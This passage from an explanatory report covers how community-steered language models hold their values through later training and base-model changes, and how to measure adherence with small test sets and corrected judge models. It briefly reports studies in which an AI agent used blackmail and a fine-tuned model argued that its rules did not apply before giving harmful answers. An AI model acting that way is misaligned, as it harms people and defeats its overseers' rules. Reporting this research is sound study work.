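No small community could afford that training, but the result bears on how every community decides when its model may depart from the community's usual position. A member who asks for a view from outside the tradition may be curious or in trouble. A system prompt can list the departures the community allows, but an adapter has to learn them from examples, so the training set should include some requests where the right answer is to depart from the usual position.

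Lu and colleagues found a different defense that works on open models. They limited how far the model's internal activity could move from its usual state, which reduced harmful answers to hostile prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. But this method holds the model to its default character, which may be what the community wanted to change.

### Later training

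A community may train its model again when it has new cases, and a developer may update an open model that a community has already adapted. Under the elasticity account, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2025, such training will undo some of the steering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) explain that, on this account, models resist changes made after pretraining and tend to revert to the behavior they learned during it. Pretraining uses most of the data and computation, so its effects may be hard to overwrite.

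In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned small pretrained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly to its original level, however long the models had trained on safe answers. Models that had learned harmful behavior also lost it after a few steps of training on harmless answers.

Their theory explains part of this by how varied the model's answers are. Let S be the share of the model's answers that are acceptable. In the simplest version, where training on one token has no effect on any other, the model's own distribution of answers exerts a pull on S of

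rebound = −S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

N₊ measures how concentrated the acceptable answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of their possible next tokens. N₋ is the same for unacceptable answers. If acceptable answers always continue with the same token, N₊ is 1. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 0.1. With S at 0.9 and N₋ at 0.1, the pull is −0.89 when N₊ is 1 and −0.08 when N₊ is 0.1. The training data also exerts a pull, which can strengthen or outweigh this one.

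The experiments were consistent with the theory. Models trained on safe answers that followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. So members who write demonstrations should avoid stock phrases. If every answer about ceremonies begins "As our elders teach", later training may erase the behavior more easily.

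The models did not return completely to their pretrained state, though. Huang, Chen and Dong reversed the training until each model scored about the same as it had at the start, then trained it on the original examples again. Models that had spent longer on those examples the first time relearned them faster. A community that keeps its examples may therefore be able to restore lost behavior quickly, but values it has trained away could also come back quickly.

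Other results suggest that steering lasts longer if it comes earlier. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. All the models then had the same post-training, with more than 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents chose the harmful option in 9 percent of test dilemmas, against 34 percent for the model trained without them. This fits the idea that early training lasts. But adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a relatively small amount of text near the end can also steer a model, despite all the text before it.

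Results were more mixed for a 120-billion-parameter model. Researchers added synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution during midtraining, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations and later on mathematics problems. In a test where an AI agent could use blackmail, models trained on the documents did so about 18 percentage points less often than the control at every stage. They also did better at first when a user pushed back or when two values conflicted, the situations a community would care about most, but they lost that advantage after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The smaller models trained by de la Fuente and Conmy, and by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, also lost some of their gains after unrelated training.

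Later training can also work against the steered values. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of behavior fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a version from before the reinforcement learning. On the two medical tests, where the new training applied directly, the two versions' drops were much closer, at 0.26 and 0.33. Part of the protection may have come from the large amount of reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had none.

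Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well a constitution survives when later training rewards breaking it. They used synthetic documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on five rules (avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favor America). They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that were reworded in a particular way. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of new requests of this kind, while the original model given the same rewards did so for 82 percent. After 120 steps, the two models hardly differed.

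Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, the trained model argued in its written reasoning that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model, so it had not simply forgotten them. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore its earlier caution. Explaining the reasons behind the rules also made little difference, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments.

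Some rules weakened even when the new rewards did not directly oppose them. The preference for America often did, while the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. Nothing about the two preferences obviously explains the difference. A community can't infer from one intact value that the others are intact, so it should test each value it cares about after any further training. Khursheed and colleagues used a single model and trained it on each constitution only once.

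A community that uses an adapter can avoid much of this problem. LoRA leaves the base model unchanged, so when new cases arrive, the community can discard the old adapter and train a new one from the base model on all the examples, old and new. Continuing to train the old adapter on only the new cases risks weakening what it learned from the earlier ones.

### Replacing the base model

A community can move a system prompt, a constitution or a store of cases to a new model by copying it. Clifford and colleagues found that models often apply the same principles differently, so the copy may not have the same effect, and the community has to run its tests again. If it also changes the embedding model used for retrieval, it has to recalculate the vector for every stored case, since vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.

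An adapter is much harder to move. Its matrices have to match the dimensions of the base model's, so it can't be attached to a model with a different design. An updated version of the same model may have the right dimensions, but the adapter learned to correct the old weights. If the update adds a change D to the old weights W, attaching the old adapter gives

W + D + (α / r) × BA

which works well only if D doesn't interfere with the correction.

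In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B for a general-knowledge test. They then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After each stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, when the base model had been updated the most times. The kind of update seems to matter as much as the amount, so even a small update may make an old adapter less effective.

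ReLoRA uses the old adapter as the starting point for a new one. It converts the update, D, into the same compact form as the adapter, then searches for the best weights for combining the two. On a task of sorting news posts by topic, combining them at full strength gave 35.6 percent accuracy. Giving the update a weight of 0.6 and the adapter a weight of 1.9 raised this to 77.2 percent. Fine-tuning then continues from this combination, with a penalty for moving far from it that is later reduced. Xu and colleagues report that ReLoRA made adapters ready up to 8.9 times faster than other methods and raised accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points.

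The savings matter most to companies that maintain many adapters. In one example, retraining a single adapter takes about four hours on one data-center processor, so 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 hours. A community with one adapter and 300 examples has little to gain from a faster method. It is better off keeping the original examples, members' reasons and training settings, which it can use with any model that allows fine-tuning.

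Saved preference pairs may suit the new model less well, because the rejected answer usually comes from the old model and the new one may never make the same mistake. Demonstrations and written reasons don't depend on the old model's errors. The community can reuse synthetic documents but has to pay to train on them again. A community that fine-tuned a hosted model has the least control over when it has to switch, because the company decides when to retire the base model.

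### When the community changes

Even an unchanged model becomes outdated if its community changes. Suppose new people replace a tenth of the members each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave. After five years, about 41 percent of members would have had no part in the original judgments. Those who stay may change their minds too. A community can check for both kinds of change by having current members rejudge some of its oldest cases each year.

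The effort a revision takes depends on where the community stores its values. Adding an exception to a system prompt takes a few minutes once members agree on the wording. In a retrieval store, the community can replace an outdated verdict without changing the rest, though it should also look for older cases that imply the same verdict. Voting again on a whole constitution takes longer. If 200 members each cast 30 votes at ten seconds a vote, the voting takes five minutes per person, or about 17 hours in total.

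Revising trained values takes more work. With an adapter, members have to find every example that reflects the old view, correct it and train again. With synthetic documents, they also have to generate and check new text, because one changed principle may appear in thousands of documents. In both cases they should start again from the original base model, because training a model out of its old values can leave traces that make those values easy to bring back, as Huang, Chen and Dong found.

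The table shows how each method fares. Where it says "untested", none of the studies above measured the effect for that method.

| Method | Long conversations | Pressure from users | Later training | New base model | Change in the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or constitution in the prompt | Fades; repeating it slows the loss | Gave way most easily in small models | Text stays the same, but the model may apply it differently | Copy and retest | Edit the text; members may need to vote |
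| Fixed examples in the prompt | Untested; may fade like a system prompt | Untested | Same as for a system prompt | Copy and retest | Replace the outdated examples |
| Retrieved cases | Untested; may last better if added beside each question | Untested | Same as for a system prompt | Copy and retest; new vectors if the embedding model changes | Replace the outdated cases |
| Training on text generated from a constitution | Untested for community values; trained manner can still shift | Held up best in small models, mainly for tone | Partly survives unrelated training; opposing training can overcome it | Reuse the text, but train and test again | Generate, check and train again |
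| Adapter trained on members' examples | Untested; trained manner can still shift | Untested | Contrary examples can reverse it quickly | Usually train a new adapter and retest | Correct the examples and train again |

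## Testing whether the steering worked, with few test cases

A community has to test its model after steering it, and again whenever it changes the method or the base model. With a few hundred test cases, it can detect a large improvement or a common failure, but it can't measure how often the model follows its values to within a few percentage points.

### What a score on 100 cases means

Suppose members accept 90 of a model's 100 answers. Another 100 questions would probably give a slightly different count, so the community needs a range of true adherence rates that fit the result. The usual choice is a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such intervals contain the true rate.

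In the exact method, the lower end of the interval is the acceptance rate at which a model would get 90 or more answers accepted only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get 90 or fewer accepted 2.5 percent of the time.

| Answers accepted | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 27 of 30 on one topic | 73% to 98% |
| 9 of 10 on one topic | 55% to just under 100% |

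A test of 100 cases spread over ten topics therefore reveals little about any single topic.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures, just as a faultless sample of synthetic documents doesn't rule out errors in the rest. A model that passes all 300 cases could still fail on 1 percent of questions. If members ask it 10,000 questions a year, that would be 100 bad answers.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula,

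p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of answers accepted. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for benchmarks with many questions. On small tests it can give absurd results. For 27 of 30 the upper end is 101 percent, and for 30 of 30 the interval has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 cases, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, because the exact interval is slightly wider than it needs to be. For 90 of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 83 to 94 percent.

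All these intervals assume that the cases are a random sample of members' questions and that the verdicts are independent. If a few members judge most of the cases, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Comparing two methods

Miller also gives a formula for how many cases a comparison needs. With one answer per case, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the true difference between the two methods and V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a case. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

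Suppose one method has an adherence rate of 80 percent and the other 90 percent. If you test them on different cases, V is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.25, and each method needs about 196 cases. If you test them on the same cases, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.13 and about 100 shared cases are enough.

Testing both methods on the same cases helps because a hard question tends to lower both scores, so an unusually hard sample affects the difference much less than either score. With these figures, the better method succeeds where the other fails on about 12 of 100 cases, and the reverse happens on about two. The other 86 cases don't help tell the methods apart. If the two methods' results were unrelated, sharing cases would not reduce V.

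A community with few test cases still can't reliably detect small improvements. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a community can gain some precision by collecting several answers to each question. In another of Miller's examples, collecting two answers per question reduces the variance by a third and collecting four reduces it by half, but someone has to judge the extra answers.

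Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. If a community writes 30 cases in ten ways each, and results for different wordings of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. On one benchmark with several questions about each text, clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones.

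Comparing many versions on a few cases is especially unreliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer-support requests. The prompt that scored highest on 20 random requests was the wrong choice 43 percent of the time. With 80 requests, a proper analysis could nearly always rule out the worst prompt, but only about two of the other seven.

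### Correcting a judge model

A judge model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it sometimes rejects acceptable answers and passes unacceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers it rejects.

If members would accept 200 of 300 answers, a judge with 95 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity would pass 190 of the acceptable answers and 50 of the unacceptable ones. The measured adherence rate would be 80 percent, while the true rate would be 67 percent.

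*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the way the two kinds of answers add up:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 0.30 / 0.45, which is 67 percent. The denominator is also the factor by which this judge shrinks differences, so if steering raised the true rate by 10 points, the measured rate would rise by only 4.5 points.

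The formula also works for members' votes. If each member sides with the majority on 90 percent of answers, a model that always satisfied the majority would score 90 percent when one member judged each answer. A score of 84 percent would then mean that the model satisfied the majority on about 92.5 percent of answers. A community that wants to know how often an individual member is satisfied should use the uncorrected score.

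Members rate some of the answers a judge has graded to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. But if 90 percent of the model's answers are acceptable, 100 ratings include only about ten unacceptable ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film recommendations, estimated specificity from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

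Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the members' ratings alone. A judge with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity does so only when the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. At a true rate of 90 percent, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 93 percent. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

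A judge may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. Applying the same correction for the judge's errors to both models' biology results made the better model look clearly worse.

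The same thing could happen when a community compares its steered model with the original. Suppose both have a true adherence rate of 67 percent, but the judge passes 70 percent of the steered model's unacceptable answers because of their devout tone, compared with 50 percent of the original's. The judge would then pass 87 percent of all the steered model's answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the original model would give 81 percent, a 15-point improvement when adherence hadn't changed. Members therefore have to rate answers from both models.

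### Combining member and judge ratings

Prediction-powered inference starts from the members' ratings and uses the judge only to adjust them. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to

estimate = members' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the same answers)

where λ (lambda) is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on how well the judge tracks the members.

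For example, members rate a random 100 of 1,000 answers and accept 67. The judge passes 84 of those 100 but 80 percent of the other 900, which suggests the sample was slightly better than the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 67 + 0.5 × (80 − 84), or 65 percent. If the judge were equally lenient on every answer, its leniency would cancel out in the subtraction.

The table shows the 95 percent margin of error when the true rate is 67 percent and there are 100 member ratings and unlimited judge ratings. With the members' ratings alone, the margin is 9 percentage points.

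| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| 68% and 68% | ±25 points | ±9 points |
| 95% and 50% | ±15 points | ±8 points |
| 90% and 90% | ±7 points | ±6 points |

Prediction-powered inference does better here because it gives a poor judge a low weight. But Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula still works when the share of acceptable answers in the members' sample differs from that in the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample.

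Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of member ratings,

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

where members rate n of N answers and ρ is the correlation between their ratings and the judge's. For the judge with 95 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, ρ² is 0.28, so 100 member ratings out of 1,000 are worth about 134. He considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 member ratings for each version of the model.

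Current judges may not meet this standard on questions of preference. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between two answers 68 percent of the time. If people's choices were evenly split and the judge was equally accurate on both sides, ρ² would be only about 0.13.

A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with members' ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, tests on uncorrected judge scores found the most false differences when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when there is less random error. He also constructed an example in which a judge favored long answers and a new prompt made answers shorter and better. The judge's scores showed no difference between the prompts, but with 15 human ratings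 for each prompt, the corrected estimate put the new one 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale.

These methods treat the members' ratings as the truth, so they can't correct for members who misread an answer or don't represent the community. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert human ratings should remain the standard for evaluations that involve normative judgment, which include nearly everything a community would test here. With 100 test questions, members can rate every answer. An LLM judge becomes useful when the community has logged thousands of real questions and wants to check more of them than members can read.

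### Whether the test measures the right thing

A narrow interval doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Multiple-choice surveys are easy to score, but a model's survey answers can differ from the advice it gives. In the experiments described earlier, one model endorsed a charter in conversation but broke it in practice, and models trained to rate conformity lower in a survey gave it slightly more weight when judging real disputes.

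The two kinds of test sometimes agree. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six global ones on questions from large opinion surveys and on everyday customs. The Indian models were no closer to Indian views than the global ones, and the average American respondent was closer to Indian views than any of the models. The researchers then had 115 Indian participants write short texts, such as an essay on a favorite festival, with suggestions from a model. Suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or more exotic. A poor survey score can therefore give early warning of a problem, but a good score is weak evidence that a model gives good advice.

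Poole and Jahanbakhsh used an automatic rater to score the values expressed in advice because they thought other qualities of an answer would affect people's judgments of whether it reflects their values. The rater's scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's ratings of the same answers, though disagreement among the people may explain some of the gap. A community can more simply ask its members whether they would accept the advice.

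Even a random sample of real questions may contain few that test values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25 percent of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, about 25 of every 100 such requests would show how the model handles a conflict. The community should report the result for those requests separately, with the wider uncertainty interval that comes from having fewer cases.

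Whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is reworded needs a separate test. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used 115,000 pairs of prompts taken from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. Each pair asked a model to explain why it believed one side of an issue and then the other. On a scale where 100 means that the two answers always agreed, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19, though both models have since been replaced. The low scores may partly reflect the models following instructions, because the prompts told them what to argue. The scoring also counted refusing both prompts in a pair as full agreement, and the model with the highest score, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused 30 percent of the prompts.

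A community can write a fairer version with about 20 of its own cases. One sister might ask how to persuade her grandfather to accept a shorter wake, while the other asks how to persuade her sister to accept the full three days. Members would check whether both answers follow the same norm. They can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as spelling or the order of facts.

No sample can cover every situation. A type of question that comes up 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a test of 100 questions. Other situations have never come up, such as an epidemic that prevents funerals, and no confidence interval accounts for them. Members with different roles could spend an hour looking for failures, including in long conversations. They should list the failures but leave them out of the adherence rate, since they chose the questions to make the model fail.

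### Test cases worn out by tuning

Every time a community changes its prompt after looking at the test results, the test becomes less reliable. Suppose it tries 20 prompts that all have a true adherence rate of 80 percent. If it tests them on the same 100 cases and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 85 percent on average. The extra five points come from luck, so the prompt with that score will still average 80 percent on new questions.

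The same applies to a judge model. Arawjo warns against adjusting a judge's instructions, even informally, after reading its disagreements with the ratings used to correct it. The judge would then fit those ratings better than new ones, so the correction would understate its errors.

The community therefore needs separate cases for steering, for choosing between versions and for the final test. Krishnan and colleagues used a program that assigned each preference pair to a set based on a code calculated from its text, so identical pairs always went to the same set. Two differently worded questions about the same wake could still end up in different sets. A person should look for such near-duplicates and keep each group of them in one set.

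If the community makes changes in response to the final test, the test's cases become tuning cases, and the next final test needs new ones. Testing an unchanged prompt on a new base model leaves the cases usable for later final tests, unless the community uses the results to choose among several models or to revise the prompt.

### Dividing 300 cases

When a community sets a case aside for testing, it is mainly saving the question. The saved verdict compares two old replies, but a steered model will write a new one, so members have to judge that reply too. They can reuse the old verdict only to test whether a model picks the reply they preferred.

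For each division, the table shows the interval if members accept 90 percent of the answers. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true rise in acceptance from 80 to 90 percent when both models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

| Cases for steering | Cases for testing | What the steering cases can support | 95% interval | Chance of detecting the rise |
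|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280 | One set of inferred rules | 86% to 93% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 200 | Several sets of rules or a small retrieval store | 85% to 94% | 98% |
| 150 | 150 | A larger store or a first adapter | 84% to 94% | 92% |
| 200 | 100 | A store or adapter covering more topics | 82% to 95% | 79% |
| 250 | 50 | Slightly more of the same | 78% to 97% | 50% |

Going from 50 to 100 test cases helps much more than going from 200 to 280. Most communities could reasonably use 150 cases for steering, 50 for choosing between versions and 100 for the final test. With those 50, a community can spot a bad version but can't tell which of two good ones is better. A community that only writes a system prompt could use 50 for steering, 50 for choosing and 200 for the final test.

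After the final test, the community can add the 100 test cases to its retrieval store or train a new adapter on all 300. The new version will probably do at least as well, but the community will need new questions to confirm this.

### A short protocol

A community of 200 could test its model in one evening:

1. Before any steering, someone draws 100 questions at random from those members have asked and locks them away.
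2. The organizers write down what result would count as success. In a comparison with no ties, one model has to win at least 61 of 100 pairs to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level.
3. The steered and unsteered models answer all 100 questions with the same settings.
4. Someone who won't be judging removes the models' names and puts each pair in random order.
5. As many different members as possible judge the pairs, one member to a pair. They should not have helped write the prompt or the examples, and they should not see a judge model's verdict, which could influence theirs.
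6. Each member marks both answers as acceptable or not, chooses the better one and writes a sentence explaining why.
7. The organizers report the counts with their intervals, then read every unacceptable answer.

Suppose members accept 70 of the unsteered model's answers and 84 of the steered model's. Only the steered model succeeds on 18 of the questions, and only the unsteered model succeeds on four. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4 percent of the time. For paired results like these, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which puts the improvement between 5 and 23 percentage points. The steered model's adherence rate is between 75 and 91 percent. The community can be confident that steering helped, but the model may still give an unacceptable answer to one question in four. The four questions on which steering made things worse are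 worth examining, because they may share a cause that another sentence in the prompt could fix.

Removing the names won't fully hide which model is which, because members can tell that an answer quoting scripture came from the steered model. Members may also prefer the steered model because its answers are longer or warmer, whatever values they express. To check for this, the community can run a second comparison in which the same base model gets a general prompt asking for careful, warm answers of similar length. If members still prefer the steered model, the reason is more likely to be its values than its style.
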